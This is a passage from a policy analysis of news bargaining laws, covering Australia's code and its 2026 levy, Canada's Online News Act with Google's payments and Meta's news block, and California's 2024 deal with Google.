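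In April 2026 Sims wrote that publishers had received around A$1 billion since the code began. That is plausible, since three years of payments from both companies and two more from Google alone would come to about A$860 million on the lower estimate and A$1.1 billion on the higher.

Derek Wilding, a law professor writing about the code for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026), counts around 36 agreements, one of which covered 24 smaller publishers. Google says it signed with more than 80 news businesses. Many of these were small, so the complaint that only Murdoch's company gained is wrong. But the Australian media market is so concentrated that a few contracts were enough to satisfy the publishers with the most political influence.

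Facebook refused applications from SBS, a public broadcaster that serves Australia's many language communities, and The Conversation, which publishes articles by academics. Sims told Press Gazette that these were "two blindingly obvious" candidates and that Facebook was "running a severe risk of getting designated." The Treasury reviewed the code later in 2022, and no designation followed.

The official reason for never designating a company was that the law had worked without a designation. *Breaking the news*, a 2023 paper from the Institute of Economic Affairs, a British think tank, gives the usual account, in which companies responded to the legislation by making their own deals and so avoided designation. But the amendments had also changed what ministers had to weigh. To help SBS and The Conversation, which Facebook had left out, a minister would have had to argue that Facebook's other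 contracts were not a significant contribution, and would have risked a second news block that hurt the publishers Facebook was already paying. Each contract Facebook signed therefore made it less attractive for a minister to designate the company on behalf of the publishers it had left out.

Sims said in April 2021, in remarks reported by the marketing news site Mi3, that no deal had needed an arbitrator and that neither side would like the uncertainty of arbitration. This is good evidence that the threat worked in the first round, when the contracts ran for three or five years and nobody knew whether a minister would act. The threat faced a harder test when those contracts expired.

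### Meta stops paying

On March 1, 2024, Meta announced that it would sign no new news contracts in Australia. "People don't come to Facebook for news and political content," it said, according to The Daily Aus' *Tech giants face new News Bargaining Incentive levy*. A person familiar with the abandoned deals told the business publication Capital Brief that they had been worth A$70 million a year.

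The code binds only designated platforms, and Meta was not one. Sarah Henderson, an opposition senator, was therefore wrong when she later told the Senate that Meta had broken the law (Henderson, 2026, *News Media Bargaining (Administration) Bill 2026, second reading debate*).

Ministers could have designated Meta at that point, but the code applies only to platforms that carry news, so Meta could have escaped it by removing news from Facebook and Instagram, as it had already done in Canada. The Australian Treasury (2025) acknowledged in a consultation paper that the code offers no recourse against a platform that withdraws news. Under the payment formula, the price an arbitrator might set did not matter, because Meta would pay no more than it cost to drop news, and Meta insisted that this was very little. If Meta had been designated, publishers would probably have lost their Facebook readers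 and received no money.

Sims argues that a search engine cannot run without news, so Google could not have escaped the code in the same way. Google kept paying publishers, but on weaker terms. In 2024 it renewed many contracts, but some of the new ones allowed it to cancel after a year. Its 2025 deals with publishers including Yahoo and Australian Community Media ran for one year, according to Capital Brief, which called them cut-price.

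The two companies behaved as the formula predicts. Meta, which could leave with little loss, stopped paying, while Google, which could not leave, kept paying but shortened its commitments. Two firms are a small sample, and Google may have had other reasons to stay on good terms with publishers. But the government had let its leverage over Google weaken too. If ministers had used their power to designate Google in 2024, publishers could have gone to an arbitrator when Google offered them a one-year contract.

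### The second law

The government announced a replacement on December 12, 2024. The News Bargaining Incentive puts a levy on large platforms whether or not they carry news, so they can no longer avoid paying by dropping news. They can reduce the levy by paying publishers. To avoid it without signing deals, a company would have to leave Australia or shrink below the law's thresholds.

The plan took 20 months to become law. It appeared to stall when the Trump administration threatened tariffs on Australian goods, as UTS noted in February 2026. Meta refused to discuss contracts until the government had settled the details, according to Capital Brief, although it was signing AI deals with CNN and Fox News in the United States. A pending law usually encourages a firm to settle early, but this one encouraged Meta to wait, since a payment made before anyone knew the rules might have earned no credit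 under them.

Parliament passed the package on August 20, 2026, and it started on August 27, according to the Australian Taxation Office's *News bargaining incentive*. The accounting firm KPMG sets out the enacted terms in *Australia* (2026).

A corporate group owes the levy if it meets two conditions. It must run a social media service with more than 5 million monthly active users in Australia, or a search service with more than 10 million. It must also earn more than A$250 million a year from Australian digital advertising on those services. Google, Meta, TikTok and Microsoft's LinkedIn are expected to qualify. The levy covers search engines that use a language model to summarize their results, but not chatbots that answer without searching the internet.

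The levy is 2.75 percent of Australian digital advertising revenue from two financial years earlier, so the 2026–27 levy uses 2024–25 figures. Several news reports, including Reuters' *Australia Passes Law To Levy Tech Giants* (2026) and Stan's *Meta, Google, TikTok, and LinkedIn now face an Australian news law* (2026), give the rate as 2.5 percent, which was the rate in the bill the government introduced on August 13. The House of Representatives raised it just before the final vote.

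Payments to publishers reduce the levy by more than their own value. A dollar paid to a small or medium-sized news business, roughly one with turnover below A$50 million, counts as two dollars, and a dollar paid to a larger one counts as A$1.50. Two limits apply:

- The platform must have new spending with at least eight separate news groups in the year. With seven it gets no offset at all.
- No single group can account for more than 25 percent of the levy, measured after the uplift.

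A platform that spends more than required in a year can carry the excess into later years, but only if it met the eight-group minimum that year.

### What a platform saves by signing

A platform with A$2 billion in Australian advertising revenue in the relevant year would owe a levy of 2.75 percent, or A$55 million. It could offset at most a quarter of the levy, A$13.75 million, through any one publisher.

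Suppose the platform signs deals with three large publishers and five small ones. A deal with a large publisher counts at 150 percent, so a payment of A$9.17 million uses up that publisher's A$13.75 million allowance. The three large deals together cost A$27.5 million and offset A$41.25 million of the levy, leaving A$13.75 million. Deals with small publishers count double, so the platform can offset the remainder by paying the five A$6.875 million in total, or about A$1.4 million each. Altogether it spends A$34.4 million and owes no levy.

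The table compares this with two alternatives, in millions of Australian dollars. The last column accounts for a tax difference that headline figures leave out. Payments to publishers reduce a company's taxable profit, while the levy does not, and Australia taxes large companies' profits at 30 percent.

| Platform's choice | Paid to publishers | Levy | Total | Total after company tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
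| No deals | 0 | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| Three large deals and four small ones | 33 | 55 | 88 | 78.1 |
| Three large deals and five small ones | 34.4 | 0 | 34.4 | 24.1 |

The eighth deal costs the platform A$1.4 million and saves it A$55 million. In principle the eighth publisher could demand a high price for signing, but Australia has dozens of small publishers, so the platform can ask another one.

Daniel Mulino, the assistant treasurer, told a television interviewer that platforms refusing to make deals would pay 50 percent more (Australian Treasury, 2026). That figure is correct before tax for a platform that deals only with large publishers. In the example, refusing costs 60 percent more before tax and more than twice as much after tax.

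Publishers as a group would receive more from a platform that refused every deal (A$55 million) than from one that signed eight (A$34.4 million), because the government distributes the whole levy to news businesses. Mulino acknowledged this in the same interview, though he hoped for deals. Ten percent of the levy goes to the newswire Australian Associated Press and to grants for very small outlets. The rest goes to publishers in proportion to their editorial staff, with extra weight for small and regional publishers and those serving diverse communities. In the example, publishers would share A$49.5 million this way, so a large publisher with more than 18.5 percent of the weighted staff would get more from the levy than from its A$9.17 million deal.

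The law also lets a publisher collect twice. One with a Google contract can still claim a share of whatever levy Meta pays.

### From draft to Act

The terms changed three times between April and August 2026.

| Term | April draft | August 3 revision | Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate | 2.25% | 2.5% | 2.75% |
| Revenue charged | All Australian revenue | Australian digital advertising revenue | Australian digital advertising revenue |
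| Minimum number of news groups | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Most that one group can offset | 25% | About 17% | 25% |
| Value of deals with small publishers | 170% | 200% | 200% |
| Professional networks such as LinkedIn | Exempt | Covered | Covered |

The August terms narrowed the base from Australian revenue to Australian advertising revenue and raised the rate from 2.25 to 2.5 percent, which ministers said would leave the total unchanged. For a given set of companies and the same year's revenue, this holds only if advertising makes up 90 percent of their Australian revenue. Publishers doubted the ministers' claim. Michael Miller, who chairs News Corp's Australian business, predicted that the new terms would "gut the incentive" to offer publishers a fair price, in a statement carried by PIJI, a body that studies public interest journalism. Adding LinkedIn and charging more recent revenue made up for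 some of the narrower base. The April draft had used figures from three years earlier (KPMG, 2026).

Large and small publishers disagreed about how many deals to require and how much any one company could collect. Small regional papers wanted more mandatory deals because these would spread the money further. Nine and News Corp argued that a lower cap on each company's share undervalued the businesses that employ the most journalists, according to AdNews' *Last minute News Bargaining Incentive tweaks 'a meaningful improvement'* (2026). The government needed votes and settled with the Opposition on August 12. The final version required eight deals, which favored small publishers, and restored the 25 percent cap, which favored large ones.

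Then the Opposition pushed for a higher rate. The Treasury expected the scheme to bring in A$200–250 million a year. Henderson objected that the 2021 contracts had been worth at least A$250 million, so the new law might leave publishers worse off than the voluntary deals it replaced. The rate went up to 2.75 percent.

### Sims's objections

Sims welcomed the draft but thought it left too much power with the platforms. In The Guardian's *Labor's news levy for tech giants is much needed* (2026), he defended the original code as "extremely successful," saying virtually all publishers, large and small, had got deals. But Facebook refused to make deals with SBS and The Conversation, as Sims himself had once complained.

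Sims objects to who sets the price under the new law. Under the code, a publisher that thought an offer too low could take a designated platform to arbitration, and the platform could not avoid this by choosing another publisher. Under the Incentive, a platform needs deals with eight publishers and chooses which ones, so a publisher it passes over cannot make it negotiate, however good its newsroom. Sims proposed changing the code so that search, social media and AI companies would have to bargain, and face possible arbitration, whether or not they carried news. He also wanted the government to apply the existing code to Google at once while it worked on the other changes. Henderson similarly proposed a clause that would treat a platform as publishing news even if it had removed news.

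Extending the code in this way would have stopped Meta from avoiding it by dropping news, and would have given publishers a better price than the Incentive. The weakness of this approach is that arbitrators have to estimate what news is worth to the platform. They can do that for Google Search, but Meta could argue that news is worth nothing to a Facebook that carries none, and under the code's criteria it might well win. A levy avoids this problem because its size depends on advertising revenue, not on an estimate of the value of news.

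Wilding complained instead that the bargaining half of the law is for larger media organizations, while smaller ones depend on what remains in the levy fund. His colleague Julie Eisenberg, writing for UTS after the law passed, noted that their research center had argued from the start for a simple tax on platforms, shared among publishers without any dealmaking. She suspects that trade considerations played a part in the government's choice. A government can more easily present a tax as an incentive if the tax disappears when companies sign contracts.

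### The platforms and Washington

Meta calls the law a discriminatory tax with "no credible connection to news." It argues in AdNews' *Meta argues the NBI will leave Australian journalism dependent on its revenue* (2026) that publishers post their stories on Facebook voluntarily and keep all the advertising revenue from the readers it sends them. Meta also warns that newsrooms will come to depend on a government-run subsidy.

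The complaint that the law does not tie the duty to pay to carrying news is accurate, and the government designed it that way on purpose. As long as the duty depended on carrying news, Meta could end it by dropping news. Removing that condition prevented this but exposed the government to the accusation that it was simply taxing American companies.

The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade body for technology companies, turned that charge into a legal argument. Its *Australia’s Final News Bargaining Tax Revisions Fail to Address Fundamental Concerns* (2026) cites Australia's free trade agreement with the United States, which bars either country from making an advantage conditional on buying domestic content. CCIA argues that a smaller levy is such an advantage and that a platform gets it only by paying Australian news businesses. It adds that the law treats foreign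 companies worse than similar Australian ones, and it wants the US government to prepare trade measures in response.

The day after the law passed, Mulino defended it in Australian Treasury's *Interview with Patricia Karvelas, Afternoon Briefing, ABC* (2026), saying that it applies to any platform above the thresholds, including TikTok, and that the government keeps none of the money. This partly answers CCIA's second objection but not its first, because Chinese companies, like American ones, have to buy Australian news to lower their bills.

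By then a Republican-linked group had called the law a shakedown and asked for an investigation under Section 301, the American statute that allows tariffs in response to unfair foreign trade practices. In September a White House spokesperson, responding to a separate Australian plan to regulate recommendation algorithms, said President Trump had warned trading partners against "digital services taxes, fines, and other forms of extortion" aimed at American technology companies. *Trump administration threatens trade retaliation over Australia’s tech regulation*, by the Australian trade policy campaign group AFTINET, lists countries that have given way to such pressure, including Canada, which dropped its digital services tax in 2025. AFTINET counts the news law among the disputes between Australia and the United States.

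Australia now faces a version of the threat it made to Google in 2021. Tariffs could cost Australia far more than its law costs the United States, and Washington can get a result without imposing them. Washington's earlier threat coincided with a delay of more than a year, during which Google moved publishers onto shorter contracts and Meta paid them nothing.

### Deals under the new law

A week after the law passed, Eisenberg wrote that the platforms had yet to choose between signing deals and paying the levy. Scott Purcell, co-founder of the Australian men's lifestyle site Man of Many, wrote that no technology company would trade "a global precedent for a discount here." In 2021 Google seems to have paid extra for private contracts so that no arbitrator would set a public price. In 2026 a platform with the same worry might prefer the levy, which it can describe abroad as a tax it opposes.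 For the platform in the example, signing eight deals saves about A$31 million a year after tax, so refusing makes sense only if it values avoiding the precedent at more than that.

It may already be too late for platforms to choose deals over the levy for the first year. Deals count only if the parties finalize them before the end of the platform's reporting period, according to the Australian Government. Google and Meta both use calendar years, and the first levy covers their 2025 accounts, which closed almost eight months before parliament voted. Transitional rules let a wider range of contracts count for that year, which may help Google, but Meta had been turning publishers away and appears to owe most or all of its levy. The first returns are due by the end of December 2026, which is also the deadline for Google and Meta to sign deals that count toward the second year.

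## Canada's Online News Act: Google's exemption and Meta's exit

Canada's government modeled its news law on Australia's code but left out the step in which a minister decides which platforms are covered, a decision no Australian minister has ever made. The Online News Act, which became law in June 2023 as Bill C-18, applies to any platform that meets fixed criteria, and the platform's owner has to notify the regulator that it meets them. By the end of that year, Meta had blocked news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada, and Google had agreed to pay news businesses C$100 million a year, about US$74 million.

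### What Bill C-18 required

The Act covers search engines and social media services that make news available in Canada and have a large bargaining advantage over the businesses that produce it. Under the regulations, a service has that advantage if its operator earns more than C$1 billion a year worldwide and the service averages at least 20 million monthly users in Canada, about half the population.

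An operator above those thresholds must negotiate payment with eligible news businesses, which may bargain as a group. If the talks fail, the *Online News Act* provides for mediation and then an arbitration panel, which uses the same final-offer procedure as Australia's code.

A platform can avoid all of this by obtaining an exemption order from the regulator, the Canadian Radio-television and Telecommunications Commission (CRTC). It must first sign agreements with news businesses and show that the agreements meet a list of criteria. Among other things, they must provide fair compensation, support the production of local, regional and national news, protect journalists' independence, and help make the Canadian news market sustainable. The CRTC has to consult the public, but it must grant the exemption if the platform meets the criteria. An order lasts up to five years and is renewable, and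 the CRTC can review it at any time.

The Act applies without a decision by a minister, so *p* in the payment formula was close to 1 for any platform that still carried news when the Act took effect on December 19, 2023.

### Meta leaves before the price is known

On July 18, 2023, Meta announced that people in Canada would no longer see posts from Canadian or foreign news outlets on Facebook and Instagram. The block began in August, before the government had published its draft rules on how much a platform would have to pay. Meta therefore left without knowing what it would owe, though that amount matters little to a firm that can leave at little cost.

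Reuters reported in late August 2023 that the number of daily Facebook users in Canada, and the time they spent on the app, had hardly changed since Meta began blocking news, according to the analytics firm Similarweb. Those figures covered only a few weeks, but Meta has now kept the block in place for more than three years, which it probably would not have done if users had left in large numbers.

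Publishers bore most of the loss. A year into the block, the Media Ecosystem Observatory, a research group at McGill University and the University of Toronto, reported in *Old News, New Reality* (2024) that Canadian news outlets had lost 85 percent of their engagement on Facebook and Instagram. Gains on other platforms did not make up for this, and their total engagement on social media fell by 43 percent. About 30 percent of the local outlets that had been active on social media had stopped posting, which suggests that the smallest publishers had the fewest alternatives. Engagement counts likes, comments and shares, so these figures do not measure lost visits or revenue. Many outlets have since built audiences on YouTube and TikTok, according to *Rumours of demise swirl for the Online News Act* (2026), a post on the Canadian media policy blog MediaPolicy.ca.

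Minor outlets still post stories from the Canadian Press news agency on Meta's platforms every day, according to MediaPolicy.ca. This could matter legally, because Meta stays outside the Act only if it does not make news available. A group of local independent television stations has asked the CRTC to compel Meta to bargain, and wants compensation for news that appeared on Facebook and Instagram after the Act took effect. Meta had earlier told the group that the Act did not apply to it, and did not respond to the application, according to Canadian Heritage's *Implementing the Online News Act* (2026), a briefing note that the responsible department wrote for its minister. The CRTC published the application in February 2026 and had not ruled by late November. If the stations win, Meta would have to either bargain or police its platforms much more closely, which would make leaving more expensive.

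### How Google got to C$100 million

On June 29, 2023, Google also announced that once the law took effect it would remove links to Canadian news from Search, Google News and Discover (its feed of recommended articles), and would close News Showcase in Canada. It had made a similar threat in Australia but had not carried it out.

The government's opening price came on September 2, in the Canada Gazette's *Regulations Respecting the Application of the Online News Act* (2023). To earn an exemption, a platform's agreements would have to be worth more than

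global revenue × 2% × 4%.

The 2 percent is Canada's approximate share of world economic output, so the first two terms estimate what the platform earns in Canada. The 4 percent is the contribution rate. The government estimated that Google would owe about C$172 million a year, which implies global revenue of about C$215 billion, close to what Google's search business earned in 2022.

Google objected that the formula set a minimum but no maximum, exposing it to unlimited liability. Several news businesses agreed and described how badly Google's withdrawal would hurt them. Indigenous publishers raised similar fears. The law was meant to help these businesses, yet they were asking the government to soften it.

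Meta's exit helps to explain why. Officials could have accepted the loss of one platform, but if Google had followed, the Act would have brought publishers no money and cut off their traffic from both search and social media. Google's threat could therefore frighten officials without being very believable, and Meta had just made it more believable by showing that a large American company would carry out such a threat.

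The two sides settled in late November 2023, three weeks before the Act took effect. Google agreed to pay C$100 million a year, indexed to inflation, which was 58 percent of the government's estimate. The payment formula gives only the most a firm will pay, and Google's maximum was probably well above C$100 million, because losing news would make its search engine worse. Officials had such a poor alternative to a deal that Google could bargain the price far below that maximum. Google's agreement to pay at all suggests that it did not want to leave.

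The government's claim that C$100 million was consistent with what Google had paid in other countries is doubtful. The lower estimate of Google's payments in Australia is about A$130 million a year, which was worth more than C$100 million at the time, and Australia has two-thirds of Canada's population.

### The regulations change to fit the deal

Australia's parliament amended its bill to bring Facebook back. Canada's parliament had already passed its law, and Google had warned that some of its objections might require amending that law. The cabinet instead rewrote the regulations, which it could do without a vote in parliament. The Canada Gazette published the final text as the *Online News Act Application and Exemption Regulations* (2024).

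| Term | Draft, September 2023 | Final, December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Payment required from Google | More than global revenue × 2% × 4% (about C$172 million) | C$100 million a year, indexed |
| What counts toward it | Money and benefits in kind | Money only |
| Time to notify the CRTC | 30 days | 180 days |
| Agreements needed | Enough to cover several kinds of publisher | One, if it is with a group open to every business that responded to a public call |
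| Share that publishers must spend on producing news | "Some or all" | A majority |
| Limits on broadcasters' share | None | 30% for private broadcasters and 7% for the public broadcaster, CBC, under a single agreement |

The C$100 million provision applies to the search engine with the largest share of Canadian internet advertising revenue among those the Act covers. It does not name Google, but only Google fits that description. The law firm Cassels called this the codification of Google's deal with the government. One reason for the provision, according to the official explanation in the Canada Gazette, was "to ensure Google's continued participation" in the Canadian news market.

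Google also won the longer notice period. It had feared that with only 30 days, publishers could force it into arbitration before it finished the agreements it needed for an exemption. It used almost all of the extra time, notifying the CRTC on June 7, 2024, nine days before the deadline. The final rules also state that agreements need not include payment for merely helping people reach news, which addressed Google's complaint that the Act taxed links. As in Australia, Google was willing to pay publishers but wanted to avoid a precedent that other countries could apply to Search.

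Publishers also gained a few things. The draft would have let Google meet part of its obligation with non-cash benefits, whose value would have been open to dispute. The final rules require cash and provide for the same sum each year, so a shortfall is easy to spot.

### What Google has paid

From February to April 2024, Google invited news businesses to come forward, and more than 600 of them, running 1,435 outlets, responded. It chose the Canadian Journalism Collective, a new nonprofit, to distribute the money, and signed an agreement with it on June 6. The CRTC received 80 submissions on Google's application. It granted a five-year exemption on October 28, 2024 (CRTC, 2024).

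The order shows that a regulator can add conditions to a private contract. If the Collective broke the agreement, it had to compensate Google for certain losses, and Google could deduct that compensation from future payments. The amount was unlimited, so a mistake by the Collective could have cost newsrooms their money. The CRTC capped it at 2 percent of the annual contribution, or about C$2 million. It also required Google to work with the Collective on admitting new members every year, and to report any amendment or termination of the agreement immediately.

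Google had argued that the CRTC could not use conditions on Google to regulate the Collective indirectly. It had also asked for an exemption from the whole Act, but the CRTC exempted it only from mandatory bargaining and the related rules, so publishers can still complain if Google Search treats some of them unfairly. The exemption lasts only as long as the agreement does, so Google would have to bargain if it ended the agreement.

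The Collective divides the money according to how many full-time employees each business has producing original online news. It also wanted to count freelancers, at a lower weight, as several small publishers had asked. The CRTC ruled this out because the official explanation of the regulations refers only to employees. The ruling favors larger newsrooms, since small ones rely more on freelancers.

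According to Canadian Heritage, 459 news businesses received more than C$96 million of the first year's money, an average of about C$210,000 each. In January 2026 Google paid C$102 million for the second year, and the Collective began distributing it in March. Google has paid in full both times, including the adjustment for inflation. It did not have to pay until 60 days after the CRTC's order, so the first money reached newsrooms in 2025, more than a year after the deal.

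Publishers' net gain is less than C$100 million a year, because Meta has ended the payments it made before the Act to some publishers it chose. But Google's promise has held up better than the voluntary deals in Australia, where Google moved publishers onto shorter and cheaper contracts once the threat of designation weakened. In Canada the sum is public and the same each year, and Google would face arbitration if it stopped paying.

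### Washington joins the negotiation

The Act proved vulnerable to political pressure. The United States Trade Representative, the office that negotiates American trade deals, has named it as a trade irritant in connection with the review of the trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada and with talks on American tariffs. If the United States can punish Canada for keeping the law, Canadian officials have to weigh what publishers would get from Meta against what tariffs would cost exporters.

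Canadian Heritage wrote that by April 2026 Meta had signaled interest in paying Canadian publishers to use their work in its AI products, and possibly in joining the Act's framework. Meta's conditions were an exemption and legal clarity about using news in AI. In early November, Rachel Curran, Meta's head of public policy in Canada, told Politico that news was "very likely" to return to Facebook and Instagram and that she hoped the trade talks would settle the matter, according to *News 'very likely' coming back to Meta platforms in Canada* (Shankar, 2026).

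The reported terms of a deal come from one anonymous source. On November 17, 2026, Politico cited an unnamed official as saying that Ottawa and Meta had been close to an agreement before Canada broke off trade talks in August. CityNews' *Minister says discussions with Meta 'confidential' following reports of possible deal* (2026) describes the reported proposal, under which Meta would let news back onto its platforms, seek paid agreements with publishers and fund two jobs at the Collective in return for an exemption. The proposal was reportedly part of those talks, which Canada ended after accusing the White House of making last-minute demands that threatened Canadian sovereignty.

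Marc Miller, the minister responsible for culture, neither confirmed nor denied the report and said the next day that discussions with Meta were confidential. Earlier in November he had told a television interviewer that the Online News Act and a companion law on streaming had not worked in the time the government had hoped. Paul Deegan, who heads the publishers' association News Media Canada, doubts the story. He wrote in an email to MediaPolicy.ca that only about half a dozen people on the Canadian side know what happened in the trade talks, and none of them is talking. Legree (2026) reported in *News Media Canada sees 'zero evidence' of shift* that in August, after a meeting with Miller's office, Deegan had seen "zero evidence" of a retreat from the Act.

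If the report is right, Meta offered very little. A promise to pursue deals does not oblige Meta to sign any, and two salaries are very small compared with Google's C$100 million. MediaPolicy.ca argues that Meta was going to seek AI licenses in Canada anyway and would choose which publishers to pay, as it did before the Act. Meta already has AI licenses with Reuters, News Corp, Fox News, Newsmax and Le Monde, but with no Canadian publisher.

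The payment formula predicts an offer this low from a firm that loses little by blocking news. The government currently gets nothing from Meta, so almost any offer would be an improvement, and publishers who value the free distribution would be glad to have it back.

It is unclear how such an exemption would satisfy the existing rules. For platforms other than Google, the CRTC has to consider whether the total money is enough to help sustain the news market, given the platform's share of Canadian internet advertising. Google and Facebook together received nearly 75 percent of that advertising revenue in 2024, or almost C$14 billion. Two salaries could hardly pass this test. Large AI licenses might if the CRTC counted them, but the regulations do not address whether they count.

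Ottawa would have two ways around this. The cabinet could write a special provision for Meta, as it did for Google, or the CRTC could grant an interim exemption. The Act allows an interim exemption when a platform does not yet meet the criteria but is acting in good faith and could meet them within a year. Either way, the CRTC, an independent regulator, would have to consult the public before granting a full exemption.

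Unifor, a union that represents many Canadian journalists, asked Miller on December 2 to reject any deal without fair compensation. Its open letter, *Standing up for the Online News Act* (2026), called any amount below Google's C$100 million a year a step backward. That minimum would probably keep Meta out, since Meta has chosen to go without news rather than pay on the Act's terms. Unifor's objection is stronger when applied to Google. If Meta, with a large share of the same advertising market, obtained an exemption for almost nothing, Google would have every reason to ask for similar terms.

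### Web giants or taxpayers

Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa and a longtime critic of the Act, argues that the government has already largely abandoned its policy, held for most of a decade, of making "web giants" pay for Canadian culture and journalism. In *From Making Web Giants Pay to Paying Media Giants*, Geist (2026) contends that the November 2026 federal budget marked this change by leaving taxpayers to provide about C$1.5 billion in new or renewed support instead. The total includes C$600 million related to streaming, budgeted for a single year, and half a billion dollars in tax credits for journalists' wages, which the government extended to large broadcasters such as Bell and Rogers. The budget also permanently doubled a program that funds local reporting.

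The comparison is fair for streaming and for Meta, which pays nothing. It is overstated for the Online News Act as a whole, because Google still pays and most of the C$1.5 billion is for other things. Still, the tax credits alone are worth about as much as Google will pay over five years, so the Act has become a modest part of how Canada finances journalism.

Publishers defend the Act by pointing to its results. In a News Media Canada statement when the Act passed in 2023, Deegan praised it for leaving commercial negotiation to the companies, "backed up by the teeth of final offer arbitration." No arbitrator has set a price, but Google settled when arbitration was close and has paid what it promised. The government credits the Act with C$500 million over five years. The weak point in this defense is Meta, which arbitration never threatened because the company could stop carrying news. Publishers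 had seen Facebook block news in Australia two years earlier, so they knew the risk when they asked for the law.

Publishers want platform money as well as public money. In one letter, Unifor thanked the government for the budget measures and urged it to make foreign companies pay.

### What happens in 2029

Google's exemption and its agreement with the Collective both run until October 28, 2029. If Google has no new exemption by then, the duty to bargain will apply to it again. Canadian publishers are therefore in a stronger position than Australian publishers were in 2024, when their contracts expired and only a minister could revive the threat of mandatory bargaining.

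The price at renewal may be less favorable to news publishers. The regulations set it at C$100 million a year in 2023 dollars for every exemption, however much Google earns. Canadian online advertising revenue grew about 50 percent, from C$12.3 billion in 2021 to C$18.4 billion in 2024. The September 2023 draft would have allowed the government to recalculate the required payment from the platform's revenue at the end of each exemption.

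The larger uncertainty is what Google Search will be when the deal expires. The Act assumes that people use a search engine to find links to news. Google increasingly puts an AI-written answer above the links, and readers satisfied with the answer have less reason to visit the publisher. Google would then lose less by removing news links, and its threat to do so would be more believable than it was in 2023. MediaPolicy.ca expects Google to make this argument when the deal ends.

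AI answers could also help publishers, because Google may need their reporting to answer questions about recent events, such as yesterday's election, even if it needs their links less. It is unclear whether the Act would cover that use. Publishers could argue that an answer built from their articles makes news available, while Google could reply that a summary in new words does not. The Australian levy avoids this dispute because it explicitly covers search engines that summarize their results with a language model.

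Under the agreement, members of the Collective cannot sue Google for copyright infringement when it makes their news available in the way the Act permits. During the CRTC's 2024 consultation, several publishers worried that Google might use this clause to defend training AI models on their articles. Google said the clause covered only making news available on Search, and the CRTC made no order about it. On Google's reading, publishers can still sue over training, but it is less clear whether the clause covers AI answers shown in Search.

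Publishers have similar concerns about Meta. *Canadian news publishers worried about Meta's new terms of service* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that in October 2026 they asked Meta to explain new terms that some readers thought would let it collect material from business users' websites to train AI. Meta revised the terms and said they did not change how it uses web crawlers. A license is worth less to a company that can already take the material without one.

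A parliamentary committee has recommended that the government uphold the Act in trade negotiations and consider updating it for generative AI, but the government does not have to follow either recommendation. The cabinet set Google's C$100 million payment by regulation, so it can raise or lower the amount the same way, without parliament's approval.

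## California and Google, 2024: a bill shelved for a fund

In August 2024, California lawmakers dropped two bills in exchange for a five-year program that they valued at nearly $250 million. Canada kept its law when Google agreed to pay Canadian publishers, so Google will have to bargain if those payments stop, but California kept no similar safeguard. California was also the first party to its deal to pay less than it had promised.

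### AB 886 and SB 1327

Buffy Wicks, a Democrat who represents Oakland in the state Assembly, introduced AB 886, the California Journalism Preservation Act, in February 2023. The California News Publishers Association, whose members include the Los Angeles Times and the San Francisco Chronicle, sponsored it. The original version would have made large platforms share their advertising revenue with the outlets whose news they linked to. The Assembly passed it that year, but Wicks then paused it because media companies disagreed over how to divide the money.

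By June 2024 the bill let platforms either pay a fixed sum each year into a fund for newsrooms, as Google does in Canada, or negotiate with outlets. Outlets would have had to spend at least 70 percent of the money on journalists and newsroom support staff. The bill never specified the fixed sum. CCIA's *CJPA Concerns with June 10 Amendments* (2024), a critique from the trade association that ran advertisements against the bill, quotes the clause with a blank for the figure. According to the Los Angeles Times, lawmakers hoped that Google and the news industry would agree on an amount.

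State Senator Steve Glazer proposed a tax instead. SB 1327, introduced in February 2024, would have charged 7.25 percent of a platform's receipts from digital advertising in California. The first $2.5 billion would have been exempt, according to the media advocacy group Free Press (2024), so a platform with $10 billion in such receipts would have owed about $544 million. The tax would have fallen on Google, Meta and Amazon. American Community Media's *Funded by Big Tech?* reported that the bill's supporters expected it to provide $500 million a year in tax credits for employers of journalists and another $400 million for schools.

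A platform might have escaped AB 886 by dropping news, but not SB 1327, which, like Australia's later levy, was based on advertising revenue. SB 1327 was harder to pass because, as a tax, it needed two-thirds of each house. Glazer shelved it in May 2024 for lack of votes, then revived it, and the Senate passed it in late June with the required majority. AB 886 needed only a simple majority but would probably have faced a lawsuit. Google's Jaffer Zaidi told a Senate hearing that the bill was "profoundly unconstitutional" because it could compel platforms to show content and then pay for it.

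### Google's campaign

In April 2024 Google stopped showing links to California news sites to some users, as a test, and halted planned investments in news until the state's regulatory position was clear. Mike McGuire, the state Senate's Democratic leader, called Google's threats "an abuse of power." The test was much milder than Facebook's eight-day news block in Australia, but it reminded publishers of Canada. Chris Krewson, head of Local Independent Online News (LION), an association of mostly small digital outlets, pointed to the readers and advertising revenue that small Canadian outlets lost when Facebook blocked news there.

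Removing links would not have reduced what a company owed under SB 1327. Google responded to the bill by saying it might stop funding nonprofit newsrooms nationwide, according to Local News Matters. That threat was also aimed at the people the bill was meant to help. Google gives grants to many small outlets, and Google and Meta are among LION's major funders.

Google also spent a record $11 million on lobbying before lawmakers dropped the bills, according to the nonprofit newsroom CalMatters (2026). It later promised newsrooms $55 million in new money over five years, an average of $11 million a year, which is about what it had spent on lobbying.

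### Why Wicks expected a veto

Governor Gavin Newsom had promised not to raise taxes in 2024. Bob Hertzberg, a former Assembly speaker who negotiated for Wicks, said there was "no way" Newsom would sign either bill, because he saw both as taxes. *Newsom and lawmakers bow to Google, sticking it to the news industry* (2024), George Skelton's Los Angeles Times column, reported that the governor had sent word he would veto the legislation.

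Newsom's spokesperson denied that he had taken a position on AB 886. Some of the people who say he would have vetoed it negotiated the deal, so they had a reason to make the alternative look hopeless. But according to several separate accounts, he was unwilling to support the bills, and he never said publicly that he would sign one. The legislature could override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each house, but it had not done so for more than four decades. Its two-year session would also end on August 31, and any bill it had not passed by then would die.

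A likely veto means a low *p* in the payment formula. Suppose a California law would have cost Google what Canada's does, about $74 million a year, and Google gave it a one-in-four chance of taking effect. Google would then pay at most about $18 million a year for a deal, plus what it would otherwise have spent continuing its campaign. The new money it promised newsrooms averaged $11 million a year, a plausible price for a bill that both sides thought would probably fail.

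### Google asks the state to pay

Legislators returned from their summer recess on August 5, and Wicks announced the deal on August 21. Neil Chase, the chief executive of CalMatters and a LION board member, said that as far as he knew, only Wicks's office and Google took part in the negotiations. *Google used influence, ultimatum to cut deal on California news* (2024), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Anchorage Daily News, called the result a handshake agreement. The parties put a framework in writing some weeks later, but key provisions were still undecided.

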